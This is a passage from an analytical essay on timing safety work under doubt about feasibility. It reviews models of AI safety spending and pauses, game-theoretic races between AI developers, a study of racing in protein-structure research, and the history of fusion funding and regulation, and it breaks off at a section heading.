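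Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) makes this argument about work to reduce threats to humanity's whole future. Ord, a philosopher, wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that another part of the problem was critical, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. That is roughly a *u* of 0.1, though his estimate also covers work that others would have duplicated.

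Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave human-level AI even odds of arriving by around 2040, which left a long time for plans to go out of date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a much shorter period and reaches nearly the opposite result. The model follows one AI laboratory from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The laboratory can pause capability research once, for 12 months, and use the freed computing power for safety research.

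In Gan's analysis, if safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The best time did not change when safety research became three times as productive by the end, and it moved by only about two months, for a negligible gain, when half the knowledge lost its value along the way. With both changes together, the best time moved to the ninth month, but waiting until then instead of pausing immediately lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

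Early knowledge protects every later stage, so a developer that waits for better research gives up protection in the meantime. But Gan's laboratory has no doubt about reaching its goal and is already close to it. Researchers could lose far more than half the value of their early work over the decades Ord had in mind. Gan also acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

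### What should come first even if most work can wait

Ord still thought people should set the course early, because correcting a wrong direction sooner brings benefits for longer. The same is true of training, better organisation, political influence and recruiting. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for these investments because people can redirect money, skills and influence to whatever problem turns out to matter.

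Ord made a further exception for work with serial depth, where people must finish one stage before starting the next. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. He was least sure of this point. The business examples he knew of suggested head starts of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how much longer deep research might need.

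The timing rule can accommodate Ord's exceptions if a developer can pay to shorten the lead time separately from paying for the protection itself. Suppose the goal has a 10 percent chance of being feasible, the harm is ten times the cost, and *q* is 0.5. The developer should delay the full programme, because the harm would have to be more than 18 times the cost to justify starting now. But if training a few specialists and building test equipment would cut *q* to 0.1, the average cost of waiting would fall from 0.6*c* to 0.2*c*. That preparation is worth up to 40 percent of the cost of the full programme, even though the programme may never go ahead.

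Some specific research belongs with this preparation. Ord accepted that people may need such research to learn whether a risk is credible or to win academic respect for the field. A reader replied to his essay, arguing that people also learn things from concrete research that they wouldn't learn from any amount of planning, and that a movement needs real work to attract people who want to do it.

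### Preparing for an early surprise

Cotton-Barratt (2015) answered Ord a year later in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, arguing that it can be better to prepare for the danger coming early, even when that is less likely than it coming late. Many people will have had time to work on the problem before a late danger arrives, so each extra year of work adds less than it would for an early one, when only those already at work can help.

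He compared human-level AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios to get the value of work on the early case relative to work on the late one, and he asked colleagues to estimate each ratio. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one, and that the late case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 is 3.3, work on the early case came out about three times as valuable.

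His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a boost today keeps growing until somebody needs the solution. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Under this model, work on the late problem is worth about 50% more than work on the early one.

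Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The inputs were guesses from five to eight people, and they varied widely. In the first model, the lowest answers to each question would give 0.12 and the highest would give 153. His argument about diminishing returns is more reliable than his figures. For example, if the two periods were equally likely, his other medians would favour the early case in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1.

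Doubt about feasibility has little bearing on whether to prepare for human-level AI arriving early or late, because both kinds of work are wasted if it is impossible. The doubt still affects whether to do either. Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of embarrassment would reduce work on the early case even further. Someone may rightly give an early arrival a 1 percent chance, but if it doesn't happen, the chance will probably look like zero in hindsight, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will look foolish.

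*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, challenges the idea that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon deserve priority because they are neglected and dangerous. It compares how much good the same people or money could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. More time lets a field recruit, raise money and understand the problem better. A later date may also leave society better prepared for the other difficulties that advanced AI brings, although Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

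Two Forethought researchers estimated that a future in which AI does not seize control would be worth 29 or 54 percent more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. Someone would therefore do more good by focusing on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk of a takeover by that much more than in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably can. Funders probably can't, because a small field cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. For work on problems other than AI takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on the latest date.

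The researchers warn that they might have reached a different ranking on another day, so the percentages deserve little weight. Their distinction between kinds of resources is more useful. A specialist's time may be most valuable in an early scenario and a donor's money in a later one, so the two don't have to follow the same timetable. Forethought also cautions that postponing all work for later scenarios has drawbacks.

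Models differ on when donors should spend on safety research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending nothing while human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and about 3 percent of capital a year once the median expected date is a few decades away. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommend between 5 and 35 percent a year, depending on how soon AI arrives and how hard safety is. Even after allowing for research that loses its relevance as technical approaches change, they favour spending faster than donors did at the time.

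They also tested the effect of a "fire alarm", a period just before arrival when the donor knows what is coming. In their model, six months' warning raised the measure of success by 36 percent and a year's warning by 56 percent. With a warning, the best plan was to spend more in the early years as well, although the simple rule suggests that a warning should encourage delay. This is probably because success in the model rises slowly at first and then steeply as work accumulates, so last-minute spending achieves most when earlier work has already brought the donor to the steep part.

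### Can the developer make its own warning window?

If the goal proves feasible sooner than expected, a developer without rivals can keep the machine out of use until the protection is ready, an option the rule leaves out. Its loss from starting the safety work late is then the harm or the cost of the delay, whichever is smaller. If a year's delay costs only twice as much as the safety work, 10 percent confidence in feasibility no longer justifies an early start, even if a disaster would cost a thousand times as much as that work.

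Bostrom (2026) recommends something similar for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Counting only the interests of people alive now, he finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Safety researchers could then study the actual system, so their work would be much more likely to fit it. He also warns that badly managed pauses could do more harm than good.

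Holding back a system works only if the developer controls its first dangerous use. The system may be dangerous during testing, or someone may steal it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people learn about both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting lets people stop later if they learn that the technology is too dangerous. A developer that relies on its own research to prove feasibility may therefore have created part of the danger by the time it has proof. A rival would further weaken the developer's control, since the developer could no longer decide alone when the first use happens.

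Google DeepMind's plan addresses severe risks that current or foreseeable AI systems could cause. It defers risks that would need abilities not yet in sight, such as the risk that a system might edit its own internal settings. The researchers give two reasons for waiting: some worries may prove unfounded, and protection is easier to design once they know how an ability will arise. The plan relies on having enough warning. The researchers assume that capabilities will not usually make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow smoothly, so people will see deferred risks coming.

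But gradual progress can still be fast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* itself raises the possibility that AI will speed up AI research so much that new abilities arrive before anyone has developed protection against them. It proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well. That would keep *q* low only if the lead time shrinks as fast as the warning window. Experiments and coding may speed up that much, but agreements between governments probably won't.

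### Which safety work can wait?

A developer can reasonably postpone safety work if it depends on details of a design nobody has chosen yet, if a team could finish it in the time likely to remain once the goal looks reachable, and if leaving it undone would at worst delay the product. Final tests, operating manuals and protective equipment for a particular machine often meet these conditions, and starting on them early mostly creates a risk of having to redo them once the design is chosen.

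Work that needs many stages, or the cooperation of people the developer does not control, is risky to delay. Training a profession, agreeing on standards and replacing equipment across thousands of organisations can all take longer than a developer's final steps to a working product. Research into whether a catastrophe is possible has to come before the experiment that could cause it. Work that takes few resources and would help with several possible designs should also start early, because it has a high *u* and a low *c*.

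Waiting for experts to agree is a bad way to decide when to start safety work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that disagreement about advanced AI may last until events resolve it, and that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. It recommends timing each response to suit its field and favouring investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring. A developer who is unsure whether a goal is feasible can apply the same reasoning by deciding in advance which result would trigger the postponed work, and checking that the work would still be finished in time if that result came tomorrow.

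## Does competition turn postponed safety work into skipped safety work?

A developer without rivals can postpone safety work and, if the goal proves reachable, finish that work before using the machine. When there are rivals, a developer may lose the prize during that delay, so it has a reason to skip the work altogether.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety, so the losers' precautions don't change that probability.

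A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and turning a loss into a win is worth *se*. But it also runs an extra risk of ε whenever it wins, which it would do 1/*n* of the time anyway. The gain and the extra risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*).

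When teams know their own capability, stronger teams take fewer risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the second team no longer finds competing worthwhile. In that case, only the capability gap Δ between those two teams matters.

| What the teams know | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
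| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the winner | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

These risk formulas hold when µ is at most *en*, *en* − *e* + 1 and *e* respectively. Above those limits, some or all teams choose complete safety. The first risk becomes zero, the second becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*), and the third gains an extra term, (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

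The next table starts from a race between two bitter rivals and changes one thing at a time.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity towards each other and when skill matters more than haste in developing the technology. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

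In this model, ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition in 2013, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Their result suggests that a race may become more dangerous as developers learn how hard the goal is. It also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because uncertainty in the model makes the race safer for as long as it lasts.

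### When a small lead decides the race

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, *k*₁ is its own performance, *k*₂ is its rival's, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

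More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting safety work. If research depends mostly on luck, a state that cuts safety work takes on extra risk and may still lose.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Two states that discover they are far apart can both relax, since the leader's position is secure and the follower has little hope of winning, but if they discover they are close, both may cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In other races, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the balance changes at *m* = 6. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

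The space race shows the danger of learning that a rival is close. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then gave it a higher priority, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. Secrecy can also cause a rush. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

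A low *m* is the closest thing in this model to feasibility doubt, since it can describe researchers searching many ideas for one that works. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists kept publishing important results. By 1942 governments were much more certain, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that American spending on safety then fell relative to spending on performance. Their evidence is thin. They treat open publication as a sign that nobody was sacrificing safety, although Szilard's push for secrecy was itself a safety measure. They cite the first nuclear test as an example of neglected safety, but physicists had already studied the danger of igniting the atmosphere by then.

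### The developer who is behind

A developer that is behind in a race may use a technology before anyone understands its risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether it does so depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. With moderate hostility or a weak follower, the follower waits unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close in capability, it uses the technology despite the risk.

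A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a follower will certainly lose if it waits, and losing is *e* times as bad as a disaster. If it deploys now, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 30 percent chance of winning, and otherwise it loses. Deploying is better if *e* is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5 percent, *e* has to be above 0.67.

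A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, because a follower that catches up no longer needs to gamble. This agrees with the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but differs from Armstrong's model with public capabilities, where a close second team makes the leader careless. The results differ partly because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, whereas a state in the later model can wait and learn.

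Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the total risk, and can even raise it. If states are holding back the riskiest version, a partial improvement in its safety may persuade them to use it. Economists call this risk compensation.

### How far rivals go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, a disaster can strike that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Continuing to advance is worthwhile for a firm as long as it raises the firm's profits at a percentage rate higher than the hazard rate of disaster.

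In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm immediately sees the other stop, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it kept wrongly believing that the rival was about to stop. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a growing market while the hazard rate rises. With one set of numbers for this example, the total chance of disaster is about 44 percent at the lower limit and 78 percent at the upper limit. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this kind of market, both firms reach the upper limit.

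But the firms do stop, and a higher hazard rate makes both limits come sooner. Each firm knows that if it stops at the upper limit, its rival will see this and stop too.

That reasoning weakens when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger lasts until its rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing until disaster is certain, although outcomes in which they stop are also possible. The delay may have to be very long. In the paper's numerical example, it is fifteen times the average time until disaster, because the firms care a great deal about future profits and have much to gain from a safe stop.

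A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If firms have too little trust that their rivals are rational, even rational firms never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can discourage stopping at first and encourage it only when the news is faster still. Two firms might have stopped together on an agreed date, but if each can quickly check on the other, each is tempted to carry on until it sees proof that the other has stopped. In an example where a firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being rational, stopping together breaks down once the average delay in this news falls below about 2.3 times the average time until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the delay falls below about 0.6 times that period.

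### Can a shared catastrophe deter the race?

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a larger catastrophe does nothing to discourage a developer from going first. Two players are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. A safe AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. An unsafe one costs each player *D*. Their payoffs are

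leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region, where a player deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse. The region widens as *D* grows.

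The algebra is correct, but the comparison omits the case where neither player deploys. Suppose *V* is 30, *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Payoff if neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 0 |

Leading beats following by 14 in both rows, as Tan says. But if the other player would also hold back, deploying leaves a player worse off than holding back, by 6 in the first row and 186 in the second. A bigger catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for restraint, provided a player believes the other will match it.

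The result also requires both players to be equally safe. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, *D* affects the comparison again and gives that player a reason to deploy sooner, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium. By the same formula, a player that thinks its rival is more careful has more reason to let the rival lead as *D* grows. Tan assumes that the catastrophe would harm both players equally, and compares leading and following at the same date. If holding back gave everyone more time for safety research, a larger *D* would favour holding back.

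Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In their model, the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate.

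The two results are compatible because they rest on different beliefs about the rival. The size of the catastrophe cancels out for a developer that is certain its rival will deploy at once regardless, but it matters if the rival might respond to restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

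### How much speed comes from racing?

A race can also reduce protection without any developer cutting its safety budget, because it leaves fewer months for safety work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates this effect for three AI laboratories. Each devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety throughout and chooses how much to use for capability research. The race covers the same stretch of AI development as Gan's single-laboratory model in the previous section.

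The racing laboratories take 18 months. Under a common rule that set the research share best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan separates two reasons for the difference. Each laboratory wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk, but this share depends on which reason is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

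The 18 months and the 75 percent are again inputs, not results. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of competition so that they choose to. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain this speed, but not that competition produces it. No strength of competition can explain it if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

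Stretching the period to 69 months would also take extreme restraint, since by Gan's formula only about 0.06 percent of computing power could go to capability research. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so halving capability research's share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22.

### Adding doubt about feasibility

None of these models includes doubt about feasibility. One team always wins Armstrong's race, and in Emery-Xu's model the two states' chances of winning always add to one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move forward at a fixed speed, Tan's players already have something to deploy, and Gan's laboratories will finish unless a catastrophe stops them.

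In Armstrong's model, multiplying the prize by the probability *p* that the goal is feasible does not change how careful teams are. Cutting corners can help a team or cause a disaster only if the goal is feasible, so *p* reduces the benefit and the danger equally. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and note that their results hold even if firms see the technology as a remote possibility.

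Doubt does make a difference if developers must pay a cost whether or not the goal is feasible, such as the cost of entering the race. Suppose that entry costs a fifteenth of the value of success, as in Hussain's example above, and that teams enter Armstrong's race as long as they expect to cover that cost. With µ = 2, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the results are as follows.

| Belief that the goal is feasible | Teams that enter | Risk of disaster if it is feasible | Overall risk of disaster |
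|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 100% | 5 | 60% | 60% |

Proof of feasibility therefore makes the race more dangerous by attracting more teams. The danger also limits how many teams enter, since winning is worth less if it may end in disaster. The calculation treats newcomers as equal to the teams already racing, which probably exaggerates their effect. In Armstrong's model, if capabilities are public, newcomers far behind the two leading teams add nothing to the risk.

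Proof can raise the risk even if nobody enters. Rivals learn something about a team's capability from its public breakthrough. With the same µ and *e*, two teams would face no risk if they knew nobody's capability, but a 42 percent risk if they learned each other's. A breakthrough that shows which approach works may also make the race more decisive, because extra effort is then less likely to be wasted on an approach that fails. But if it shows that one team is far ahead, the others may give up, and the leader can be careful with little danger of losing.

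The cost of safety work itself brings in the postponement described in the previous section. Suppose that safety work costs *c* whether or not the goal is feasible. If the goal is feasible, skipping the work raises the developer's expected winnings by *G*, because it arrives sooner, and raises its own expected loss from a disaster by *B*. It gains by skipping the work if

*c*/*p* > *B* − *G*.

For example, suppose *c* is 1, *B* is 5 and *G* is 1. The right side is 4, so the developer skips safety work while its belief in feasibility is below 25 percent. Once the goal is proven feasible, the left side falls to 1 and the developer should do the work it had put off. But if the proof attracts close rivals and *G* rises to 4.5, the right side falls to 0.5 and the developer skips the work even though it is certain the danger is real.

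In this example, competition turns postponed safety work into skipped safety work because *G* rises almost as high as *B*. If the developer would lose 20 instead of 5 in a disaster, it would still have good reason to do the work under the same competition. Proof of feasibility can therefore make a developer more careful when it bears most of the harm, and less careful when other people do.

### Evidence from a scientific race

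Models can show that promising goals might attract rivals and lead to hasty work, but not that they actually do. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested the idea in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when teams make progress and scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail the experiment captured.

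Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations the protein structure would receive. They based these predictions on facts that researchers could have known before they started, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, a 60 percent increase. Researchers finished these projects more than two months faster, and the projects' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

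Hill and Stein's results barely changed when they adjusted for measures of difficulty, to account for the possibility that important proteins are harder to study. They also looked at publicly funded structural genomics groups, which aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other researchers' structures. Quality fell more steeply with potential among the researchers who were competing to publish. If difficulty explained the pattern, the decline should have been equally steep in both groups.

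In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how promising or competitive a project appeared. Scientists in several fields expected more competition for promising projects. When they believed a project was very competitive, they worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

This is good evidence that competition can lead researchers to skip careful work. It is weaker evidence about feasibility doubt, because a project's potential measures how important its result would be, and Hill and Stein did not follow what happened after somebody proved a doubtful goal feasible. The quality of a protein structure also differs from safety, because a poor structure mainly wastes other scientists' time and money, and later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality. That usually required a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that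 these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

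## Fusion: did decades of doubt delay the safety rules?

Fusion power plants would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Existing nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy nuclei. Governments have paid for fusion research since the 1950s, but nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put off writing rules for fusion plants until somebody had successfully tested the technology.

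### More energy out than in

Hydrogen bombs have released fusion energy since 1952, so the doubt was about controlled fusion. Researchers measure progress towards it with a ratio called Q. The NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) defines Q as the energy of the fusion products divided by the energy that heats the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which nuclei fuse. If Q is above 1, the fuel gives out more energy than it took in.

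A power plant needs a higher Q because it loses energy at other stages. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the electricity feeding the heating equipment reaches the fuel, and that the plant turns a fraction *b* of its heat into electricity. The heat consists of the fusion energy plus the energy that went into the fuel, so the plant can power its own heating when

*ab*(*Q* + 1) = 1.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, Q has to be 4 before the plant has anything to sell.

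On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, became the first to get Q above 1. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules, for a Q of about 1.5. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. A plant with equipment that inefficient and the same *b* would need a Q of about 365 just to power itself.

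This result, which physicists call ignition, established that controlled fusion is physically feasible. Its commercial feasibility is still uncertain, since a plant must also run reliably for years, make its own tritium and sell electricity at a competitive price.

### Money did not follow belief closely

In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion in heated gas. The laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 percent certain. Within months the researchers withdrew the claim after finding that the neutrons they had detected came from another process. Governments kept funding fusion anyway. Ten years later Soviet scientists reported much better results from a design called the tokamak. A British team confirmed the measurements in Moscow, and American laboratories soon switched to tokamaks. Choi's model predicts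 a similar response when a rival shows that a hard step is possible.

American spending on fusion grew severalfold in the 1970s, when oil was scarce and expensive. A 1980 law called for a demonstration plant by the end of the century. Oil prices then fell and so did the fusion budget, which Congress cut by about a third for 1996. The physics was still improving, and in 1997 the European machine JET reached a Q (fusion power divided by heating power) of about 0.67, a record at the time. Public funding seems to have followed energy prices more closely than confidence in the science.

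Cold fusion, by contrast, set off a rush almost overnight. After Pons and Fleischmann claimed in March 1989 to have achieved it, laboratories around the world tried to repeat their experiment before anyone had established what the danger was. The experiment needed little more than palladium, heavy water and a battery. If ordinary fusion had produced the heat that the two chemists reported, the neutrons would have killed anyone working nearby, and critics took the chemists' good health as evidence against them. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew its result within days because its detector had been reacting to heat. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research. By early May most physicists had rejected the claim, and in November a US government panel advised against a special research programme.

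Private investment in conventional fusion has two peaks, one on each side of ignition. The industry's trade association surveys companies every summer.

| Year to mid- | Money that private fusion companies raised |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about $2.8 billion |
| 2023 | about $1.4 billion |
| 2024 | about $0.9 billion |
| 2025 | $2.64 billion |
| 2026 | $4.48 billion |

The 2025 figure comes from World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* and the 2026 figure from its *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*.

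The first surge therefore ended about five months before ignition, and funding fell for the next two years. Higher interest rates were discouraging investment in many industries at the time, so funding might have fallen even further without ignition. An engineering result probably did more to start the surge. In September 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spin-off, tested an unusually strong magnet that could confine plasma in a smaller, cheaper machine. Three months later the company raised $1.8 billion. But the National Ignition Facility had come close to ignition in August 2021, so investors may also have expected it to succeed.

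Some later money went to approaches closer to the one that achieved ignition. Pacific Fusion, which plans to compress fuel with electrical pulses, raised $900 million in a round that the 2025 survey counted. In the following year, the laser company Inertia Enterprises raised $450 million, but Commonwealth, which uses magnets, had the largest round, at $863 million. The survey covered 23 companies in 2021 and 56 in 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association. Six joined in the last year and three withdrew.

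Other counts are higher because they include more companies. Nuclear Newswire's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) reports European figures that put total funding at €13 billion for 77 companies by September 2025, more than eight times the 2020 level. Governments also fund fusion. The US government provided about $1.5 billion for fusion research in 2024, although the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that part of this pays for maintaining nuclear weapons. The European Union has put €6.8 billion into ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 nations are building in France, according to Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR*.

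This record is evidence against the claim that doubt lifts suddenly. Investors put money in before the decisive experiment, and many of them backed machines quite unlike the one that succeeded. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* reports that about 70 percent of companies expect a fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, but none has yet shown that it can.

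### What could go wrong at a fusion plant

Fusion carries no risk of a runaway reaction because it continues only while the machine keeps the fuel hot and confined. If that equipment fails, the reaction stops. Fission, unlike fusion, is a chain reaction in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, so operators have to keep it under control.

The main hazards are radioactive materials. Tritium, a radioactive gas with a half-life of about 12 years, seeps through hot metal and can get into drinking water. Neutrons from the reaction also make the machine's structure radioactive, and the plasma wears the inner wall into radioactive dust. The NRC expects ITER to hold up to 4,000 grams of tritium, while companies have told the agency to expect roughly 500 to 1,000 grams in their plants.

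The NRC's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, thought the agency's staff had understated these hazards. In their letter *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), they estimated that an accident releasing about 50 grams of tritium or more would require an evacuation under federal guidelines. They also warned that radioactive parts near the plasma would keep producing heat after shutdown, at densities similar to those in some fission reactors. The NRC acknowledges this heat but does not expect plants to need emergency cooling systems to remove it.

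Someone could also use a fusion plant's neutrons to turn uranium into plutonium for weapons. The plant's ordinary fuel contains neither metal, so an operator would have to bring in uranium or another suitable material.

These hazards make fusion a weak test of the hypothesis. A bad accident could contaminate a neighbourhood, but companies and regulators have less reason to fear a disaster than they would with a technology that could run out of control. If they prepared late, the low hazard might explain the delay just as well as doubt about feasibility would.

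### Safety research continued while the rules waited

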